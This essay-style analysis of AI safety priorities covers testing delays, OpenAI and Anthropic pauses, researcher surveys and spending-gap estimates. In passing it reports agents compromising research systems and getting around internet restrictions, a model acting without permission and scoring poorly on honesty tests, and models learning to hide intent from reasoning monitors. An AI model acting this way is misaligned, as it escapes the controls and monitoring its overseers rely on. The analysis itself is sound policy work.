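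In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die and advanced AI might give them much longer lives. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. In the simplest version of his argument, successful AI would prevent all of these deaths, so another year of safety work is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points.

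This rule allows quite a long wait when testing works well, even though it sounds like an argument for haste. With the invented testing curve above, someone who applied it would also stop after about 14 weeks. For many of the values that Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Giving weight to future generations would lengthen the wait.

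Laboratory testing reveals some but not all flaws without exposing the public to them, and the testing itself can be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. It therefore fits neither Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption nor Gans's perfectly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei notes that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Even so, the incident and the extent to which AI had begun to speed up its own development convinced him to call for slower progress. The break-in was the kind of lesson Gans hopes for, learned with little harm. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

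### Months, days and hours

Testing time is hard to measure because people use different start and end points. OpenAI said it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had had six months with GPT-4, while OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days with its newest models. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

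OpenAI's reply could be right, because a shorter test can contain more work. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If safety testers had the same help, and a day of an agent's work were as good as a day of a person's, two weeks of testing would contain about as much work as eight weeks without agents. It is doubtful that the agents' work is that good, because more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

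Some parts of the process take time no matter how many testers there are. A developer has to fix the problems testers find and then retest the model, and some failures appear only after a model has been running for weeks.

The depth of testers' access matters as well as the time they have. A tester who can only send questions to a finished model may learn less in a month than one who spends a week reading its training records and talking to the people who built it. Anthropic recently let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei wants every leading developer to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that the laboratories have let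 evaluators in but have not yet given them the promised level of access, partly to protect trade secrets.

METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, the models now improve about as much during four weeks of testing as they used to in eight weeks, and a test of fixed length covers a shrinking share of what needs checking.

Most testing used to come before public release, but a model can do damage earlier, while its developer is training it or using it internally. Amodei therefore proposes that developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) or using it internally.

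### OpenAI's pauses and the freed chips

On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

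*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) said in its headline summary that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's own measurements, described by The Next Web, complicate that summary for one of the restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and it moved the model to more secure systems. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decrease.

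Together these percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%, so the restriction left very few chips idle. The measurements don't show how much of the work on other models was safety research, and some of it probably made those models more capable. Restricting one model can give people time to study it without slowing the whole company much.

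OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that pausing the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Because the pause also covered evaluation, at least some of the time went into security and other repairs rather than more testing.

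Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse than its predecessor on honesty tests and had gone ahead with tasks without permission. Testing changed a decision in this case, but the case is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety before profit, because customers don't want such a model either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business.

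### Anthropic's six weeks

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause. By September, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down. He thought the pauses proposed in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. With current models, he believed, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the planner's rule, his view implies that −p′(t) was close to zero in 2023 and had since become large.

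On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

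The staff transfer may matter more than the six weeks. Glass.ai counted 119 full-time safety staff at Anthropic in March, so another 100 would nearly double that number if they stayed. If they returned to their old jobs after six weeks, they would add only about 12 person-years of work.

Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei called the delays costly, as Scripps News reported, but gave no sum. As a rough illustration, if the next model would have raised revenue by a fifth (an invented figure) and reached customers six weeks late, the company would lose about $750 million at its revenue rate for the first half of 2026. That is roughly twice the estimated cost of all the computing power it used for safety research in those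 six months.

Outsiders can't check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the decision was not new. The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in it can have legal consequences.

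Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors thought the delay was free or even profitable.

### How much time the measures buy

The last of Anthropic's measures concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. Once the company has cleared the model for internal use, its staff may use it for work on safety, security and alignment. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

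Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much such waits would delay later milestones. The first two columns of figures come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same project's model, so it isn't an independent check.

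| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new model. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the delay isn't many times longer. These are middle estimates with a wide range, and Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

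None of these waits would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require waiting nearly six months after every new model.

The six-week delay in pretraining does even less by this measure. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei also acknowledges that smaller-scale work continues, and he expects it to recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report. The two men may be measuring different things, since a company can release its next model several weeks late and still reach a dangerous level of capability almost on schedule.

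Safety staff still get six weeks to work on security and alignment before the next big training run. But two or three days is the more relevant figure if the aim is to let safety knowledge catch up with capabilities.

### A longer wait for everyone than for oneself

The 14 days and the 60 to 90 days are the same kind of measure, and they differ by 46 to 76 days, though that difference is not necessarily the gap from the social optimum. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sees the difference as a moral failure. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He calculates that six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would give humanity 84 more days.

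A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but if they all wait, the order stays about the same. So a purely self-interested company could sincerely want a long wait for everyone and still choose a short one for itself. Suppose that in the invented example, each week of waiting alone costs the company another $625 million because its chance of finishing first falls. It would then test for two weeks if acting alone but favour six weeks for the whole industry. The planner would still want 14 weeks. The four-week difference between the company's two choices reflects what the race costs the company, but leaves out the losses that would fall on everyone else.

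A company that cared about everyone's losses could behave in much the same way. Amodei's stated reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If waiting alone lets careless developers take the lead, h is higher than it would be if all developers waited together.

| Who chooses | Wait if nobody else waits | Wait if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that bears 1% of the loss and wants to finish first | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
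| Firm that counts everyone's losses, if waiting alone adds 0.1% to the risk each week and a common wait adds 0.01% | 3 weeks | 14 weeks |

Amodei's two numbers therefore can't show which kind of company Anthropic is. In both rows, though, companies that act separately wait less time than would be best for society. His proposal is some evidence that he, as the head of a leading laboratory, believes this about his own industry.

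It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because Anthropic has started to bear the burden of the 14 days, but calling for 60 to 90 requires little of it until a law passes. Amodei might also have chosen a number he thought Congress would accept, and he suggests it only as a starting point that a government agency could increase substantially. A common rule might benefit Anthropic by preserving its position, although a company that relies heavily on its newest models for research would lose a lot by waiting.

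Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research needs. He doubts that one or two more years would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, and thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, 60 to 90 days is also much too short, and the difference between Amodei's two numbers is only a small part of the gap.

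## What researchers and insiders say about the priority of safety

Another way to judge whether safety gets enough effort is to ask the people who build and study AI. In a December 2024 survey, 72% of AI researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Hardly any of these people say how much more effort safety needs, so their testimony is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

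### Four surveys and one question

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first, from 2016. Respondents said how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", choosing from five answers that ranged from "much less" to "much more". Safety research was defined as AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. Risk reduction that results from better capabilities didn't count.

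| Survey | People invited | Response rate | Answers to this question | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 167 | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | About 4,300 | 17% | 263 | 68% |
| October 2023 | 18,459 | 15% | 1,329 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | At most 1,580 | 72% |

The number invited in 2016 comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). AI Impacts published the results of the latest survey only in September 2026, and the figures here are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

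Few people answered this question in the early surveys because each respondent received a random selection of questions. This makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 2016, 6 for 2022 and 2.5 for 2023. The rise from 49% to 68% is therefore too large to be due to chance, but the small rises since then could be.

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It added four other venues from 2023. That year, researchers from the original two gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample probably didn't change the results much. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest survey, according to Portfolio, because these companies publish less and less at such venues. Most respondents therefore judged society's priorities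 without seeing how these companies divide their staff and compute.

### The people who didn't answer

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts reached didn't take part in its survey. If researchers who want more safety work were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be 54% instead of the 70% found among respondents. They would have to be 2.3 times as likely to respond for their true share to be half.

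Such a large difference seems unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 after finding in a pilot that payment raised the response rate considerably. About 15% of the people who opened the survey answered no questions, but 95% of those who answered at least one finished it.

People who work on AI safety were probably more eager than others to take part in the survey. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, about 67% of the other respondents did too.

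Some researchers may also have not responded because they dislike the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that a tiny informal poll put this group at around 10% of non-respondents, a figure she thinks is too high. If all of them opposed more safety research and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share in favor of more would be 64%.

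The other surveys are less reliable. In 2022, 27% of respondents quit before the end. In the worst case, if none of them had reached the question and all would have opposed more safety research, the share in favor would fall from 68% to 49%. Under the same assumptions, the 2023 figure would fall only to 67%. The December 2024 survey had the lowest response rate, and AI Impacts had to remove about 470 people it had invited by mistake.

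AI Impacts also compared groups of respondents. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia also responded less often but gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation makes the sample look less worried than researchers as a whole. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else. This supports the survey's risk figures directly, but its finding on priorities only indirectly.

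Expert surveys may also over-represent optimists, because people who believe in a field's potential are more likely to work in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of such surveys.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support AI safety work, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Critics suspect bias, but Grace replies that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the surveys' funding went to respondents to reduce the suspected bias. The questions and anonymised data are public, so sceptics can check them.

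### More of what, and at whose expense?

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal in these surveys. In 2023, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but they put the date for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation at 2116. In the question about the priority of safety, Grace and colleagues varied only the examples of safety research. All respondents saw the same four examples, and half of those in 2023 also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems, which made no difference to the answers.

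The question doesn't mention a cost, and it is easy to want more of something when nobody has to give anything up for it.

In another question in the same survey, respondents did compare a safety problem with other problems in AI. They first read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54% considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet they didn't generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. Some may have expected the work to be easier once more powerful systems exist, and others may have doubted that anyone could make progress on such a hard problem.

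Respondents may also have had less extreme dangers in mind. In the latest survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for very powerful AI with the wrong goals. Since 72% wanted more safety research, at least a quarter of researchers wanted more without being seriously worried about AI with the wrong goals. An estimate that covers only catastrophes therefore can't count all of the 72% as support for a higher optimum.

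In 2023, 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. So a fair number of researchers want more safety work even though they think much of the public debate is mistaken.

Researchers can want more safety research without wanting slower AI progress. The latest survey asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower pace was chosen by 34%, the current pace by 29% and a faster one by 34%. Given how many wanted more safety research, at least 38% must have wanted more of it but not slower progress. Support for much slower progress rose from 5% to 9% between 2023 and 2024.

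### From "more" to an amount

In the invented example, the firm spends $3.5 billion on safety and the planner would spend $26.5 billion. Both the planner and someone who thought $4 billion was ideal would answer "more". That answer implies that the next unit of effort is worth its cost, but it doesn't show how many more units would be.

The 72% is informative about the size of the gap only if one also knows how widely researchers disagree. Suppose each researcher has an ideal level of safety research in mind and answers "more" whenever it is above the present level. If two thirds of the ideals lie within a factor of 1.5 of the median, the median researcher wants about 1.3 times the present amount. If they lie within a factor of ten, the median researcher wants nearly four times the present amount. (Both results assume that the logarithms of the ideals follow a bell curve.) Nobody has asked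 the researchers for their ideal amounts, so the survey result is consistent with both cases.

A target for safety spending has to include a number, such as the third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for. To find out whether researchers agree with that figure, a survey would have to tell them roughly what share safety receives now, explain that a larger share would leave less for other AI research, and ask what share they would choose.

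Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences grew more than fivefold from 2023 to 2026, so researchers who wanted twice as much safety research in December 2024 may already have it, at least by that measure. But AI has become much more capable since then, and they may now want more than they did then. The proportion who wanted more stayed about the same from 2022 to 2024 even though the safety field was growing, which suggests that researchers' ideal level was rising too.

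In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The margin of error is more than nine points and the question differed from the one asked two years earlier, so this result is compatible with no change from the 34% who preferred slower progress then.

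The American public favours caution more strongly. Asked to choose in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% also worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Here too, nobody asked respondents how far behind other countries they would be willing to fall, and most of them know little about what the companies do.

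### What insiders can observe

Employees know things about a laboratory that surveys of academics cannot reveal. Their statements are most useful when they describe something they saw themselves.

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team until he resigned in May 2024, so he knew what it had asked for and what it got. He complained in posts that the team had been short of compute and that safety had taken second place to new products. He thought OpenAI should devote much more of its capacity to preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. Fortune's sources later confirmed the shortage. His posts are good evidence about one company in 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about its competitors or about OpenAI today.

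In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a problem that outsiders would have struggled to detect. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, and its own tests show that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. One cause is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training, and supervising the reasoning along with them could teach a model to hide its intent. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing down any reasoning.

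He had little commercial reason to admit that one of his company's main safeguards is weakening. His statement about all laboratories rests on less direct knowledge, because he can't see the unpublished work of OpenAI's competitors.

Pachocki wants laboratories to develop more capable AI only as fast as they can be confident that it is safe, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing this. He does not say what share of compute or staff should go to safety. Under such a rule, the right amount of safety research depends on how well the research works, and if it works badly, the company has to slow down regardless of its safety budget.

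He also gives a reason to doubt that moving compute from capability research to safety would help as much as Gan's model suggests. OpenAI's most useful methods for alignment and monitoring came from general AI research. For example, reading a model's reasoning became possible only after researchers built models that reason in words. He therefore wants to automate AI research and direct much of it at alignment. A critic could reply that an automated AI researcher is the kind of capability that needs more caution.

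Other insiders have warned that AI could wipe out humanity but have said little about how effort is divided. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over this fear in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, then put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to The Straits Times. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

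These estimates cover different periods and depend on different conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. They are also predictions about the whole world, and working in a laboratory helps less with those than with judging how well the laboratory's monitoring works. Williams's condition suggests that he sees regulation or a slowdown as a way to reduce the danger, which is different from asking for a larger research budget.

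### Why laboratories and universities disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading laboratories that automation would lead to explosive progress. The interviewees worried most about the concentration of power and about progress speeding up out of public view. They disagreed on remedies, and some explained why particular remedies could be worse than the problem.

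Laboratory staff may expect faster progress because they see results before anyone else. They may also influence one another, or have joined a laboratory because they already believed in rapid progress. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations.

Academics are also cautious because earlier generations of AI researchers promised too much and damaged the field's reputation, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's essay describing an event held in October 2026 by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Since then the community has preferred rigorous results to predictions. The gap between the two has narrowed, because AI can already do so much that little speculation is needed. Some researchers now say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet otherwise seem to live as they did before. This is a reason not to read too much into opinions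 that people can express without acting on them.

### Insiders who defend present priorities

Not every researcher or company thinks the balance is wrong. In the latest survey, 28% of researchers didn't choose "more" or "much more". Anthropic defended its own balance in its reply to Olson's headcount, and again in August 2026, when it saw no need for a pause. But by the end of November it had delayed its next model and moved more staff to safety work.

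Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks the best available models can help secure critical systems only for a short period. Later, AI may be needed to stop rogue agents or protect people from engineered pathogens. In the rule for testing time, this increases the danger added by each week of waiting, which shortens the best delay. Pachocki accepts the argument but warns against using it to excuse recklessness.

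### Who speaks and what they stand to gain

Public resignations are a poor guide to how many employees are worried, because people who are content with their company's priorities rarely publish essays saying so. Olson's count covered more than 11,000 people at four companies. If just 1% of them thought safety effort was far too low, that would be 110 people, easily enough to account for every well-known resignation.

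On the other hand, employees who keep quiet aren't necessarily content. Those who own shares in the company, like some of Fortune's anonymous sources, have a reason to stay silent or to believe that things are going well.

Critics have interests too. Within two weeks of his posts, Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that presents itself as more careful. Safety researchers gain jobs and influence when people take the danger seriously. A chief scientist who warns about the power of future models is also advertising them, and shared safety rules could protect a company that is already ahead. These interests don't explain Pachocki's admission about monitoring very well, because customers and regulators could hold it against OpenAI.

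Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had less to gain from safety getting higher priority. Few of them worked mainly on safety in 2023, judging by the small share of papers on it that year. The others could get less money for their own work if safety became a higher priority, though some could probably have relabelled their existing work as safety.

Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, according to NDTV, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested. Giving up the equity is much weaker evidence that he is right about the danger, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

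## From spending figures to the size of the gap

Most AI researchers want more safety research, but few say how much more. Impatient_Longtermist gives one of the boldest published answers, claiming that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the whole world does. That ratio compares a high estimate of optimal spending with a narrow count of actual spending. Other defensible choices of estimate and count give shortfalls from zero to about $3 trillion a year. The range is wide mainly because nobody has measured how much safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe.

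### How to get a ratio of 3,000

Impatient_Longtermist puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, and uses Jones's range of 1% to 8% of American GDP as the optimum. One percent is $290 billion, or about 3,000 times the $100 million. The post gives 8% as $1.5 trillion, but that is only about 5% of GDP. Eight percent would be $2.3 trillion, or 23,000 times the $100 million.

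The numerator has bigger problems, because the 8% figure depends on Jones's mismatched units, and counting all ten years of cost lowers it to about 0.5%.

Spending in Jones's model also includes much more than research. It covers any consumption people give up to lower the risk, and the 4% of GDP in his Covid-19 comparison consists entirely of lost output. Suppose a new AI model would add 1% to American GDP, but the country waits a year to use it for safety reasons. The delay costs about $310 billion, or 1% of GDP that year, even if no money goes to safety research. The $100 million figure doesn't include any costs of this kind.

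The post doesn't explain what the $100 million covers. Such estimates often start from grants, as *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* does, which leaves out what companies spend on their own staff and chips. There are other signs that the figure is low. Divided among the roughly 1,100 people who worked in the field in 2025, it comes to about $91,000 each for salaries, offices and computing power together. Anthropic's safety compute alone cost around $700 million a year in 2026.

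One mismatch works in the opposite direction, because the optimum covers only the American economy while the spending figure covers the world. If every country gave up 1% of its GDP, the ratio of optimal to actual spending would be several times higher.

*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* also claims that the field is underfunded by orders of magnitude. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money.) The post extends Jones's model to include altruism. Doubling his optimum would change 3,000 to 6,000, but the post uses his units, so it isn't independent evidence. Growiec and Prettner call current safety efforts insufficient but don't calculate a ratio.

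### Many estimates of the risk

A better estimate of the gap needs a figure for the risk. There are plenty to choose from, and they describe quite different events.

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to Portfolio. The mean was 18.3%, and a quarter of the researchers said at least 25%. The question had no time limit.

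The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimates the risk of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The estimates, from May and June 2026, depend on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

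*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them read one another's anonymous reasoning and change their answers. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

| Who estimated | What would happen | By when | Probability |
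|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median (Portfolio) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Experts, median, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Experts, median, if progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Experts, mean, on dangerous capabilities (Saeri and colleagues) | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or similar | 2030 | 21.5% |

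The 21.5% figure is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since the $100 billion in damage it refers to is about a third of 1% of American GDP. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

Jones's model uses the risk of extinction over about ten years. If the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates rise in a straight line between 2030 and 2050, they reach 0.4% by 2036 with slow progress and 2.2% with rapid progress. A catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of humanity causes a tenth as many deaths as extinction, so in expected deaths these figures are equivalent to an extinction risk of between 0.04% and 2.2%, depending on the speed of progress and the death toll.

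*Introducing LEAP* includes a correction explaining that the 23% figure for the rapid scenario is the share of the panel that the average expert expects to say, in 2030, that this scenario fits best. Someone who felt sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the others to disagree, so the figure is not a probability that can be used to weight the two scenarios.

People also get time limits wrong when they repeat an estimate. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for the next decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the article text, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which would leave about four years.

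Survey answers depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% for almost the same question among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. People who come to such events are mostly already worried. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people who lead or advise work on existential risk, the median was 25% by 2100.

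Another mismatch suggests that the estimates are too low for this purpose. Jones starts from the risk if society spends nothing on safety, whereas most forecasters probably allow for the safety work they expect. If a forecaster expects that work to halve the risk, their forecast of 5% implies a 10% risk without it.

### How much do safety measures achieve?

Saeri and colleagues come closest to an expert estimate of effectiveness. They asked for each probability twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. With those efforts, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI.

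The experts thought that sensible measures would remove roughly half of these risks, the same share that Jones assumes money can remove. But they didn't say what the measures would cost, so their answers are consistent with a cost of $10 billion or $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues left the cost out on purpose, because they thought a figure such as a percentage of GDP would mean little even to experts. The scenario also describes the measures as cost-effective, so the answers can't be used to test whether they are.

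The best-documented experiment on what safety work achieves is much narrower in scope. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents search for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, and measured each with three to five public benchmarks.

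Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the score and tried again. The measure of success was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

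A model that went from 40% to 85% would have closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its gap in 60 hours. For the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, the figure was 72%.

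Twenty-eight human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven. The conditions favored the agents, because the people couldn't improve their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison.

An agent still cost far less per hour than a researcher, at about $4 compared with $150. Running five agents for 48 hours comes to $960, excluding the cost of the training chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time comes to $1,200.

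### From a benchmark to a catastrophe

None of these results measures how much the probability of catastrophe falls. Estimating that would require knowing how much of the danger comes from the failure in question, whether the fix still works on far more powerful models, and how many developers would use it.

Take the 85% of the deception gap that the agents closed on average, and make up the rest. If deception accounts for a fifth of the total risk, the fix has a 10% chance of working on dangerous models, and half of developers adopt it, the risk falls by

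85% × 20% × 10% × 50% = 0.85%

of itself. If deception accounts for half of the risk, the fix has an even chance of working and everybody adopts it, the risk falls by 21%. The benchmark result is the same in both cases, and the answers differ by a factor of 25.

Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training by trial and error, which is how developers make models more capable, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. These limits make diminishing returns, the least certain of these numbers, hard to estimate from benchmark scores. Once a model has closed 96% of a gap, more work on that benchmark can achieve almost nothing, but work on the cases it leaves out might still be valuable.

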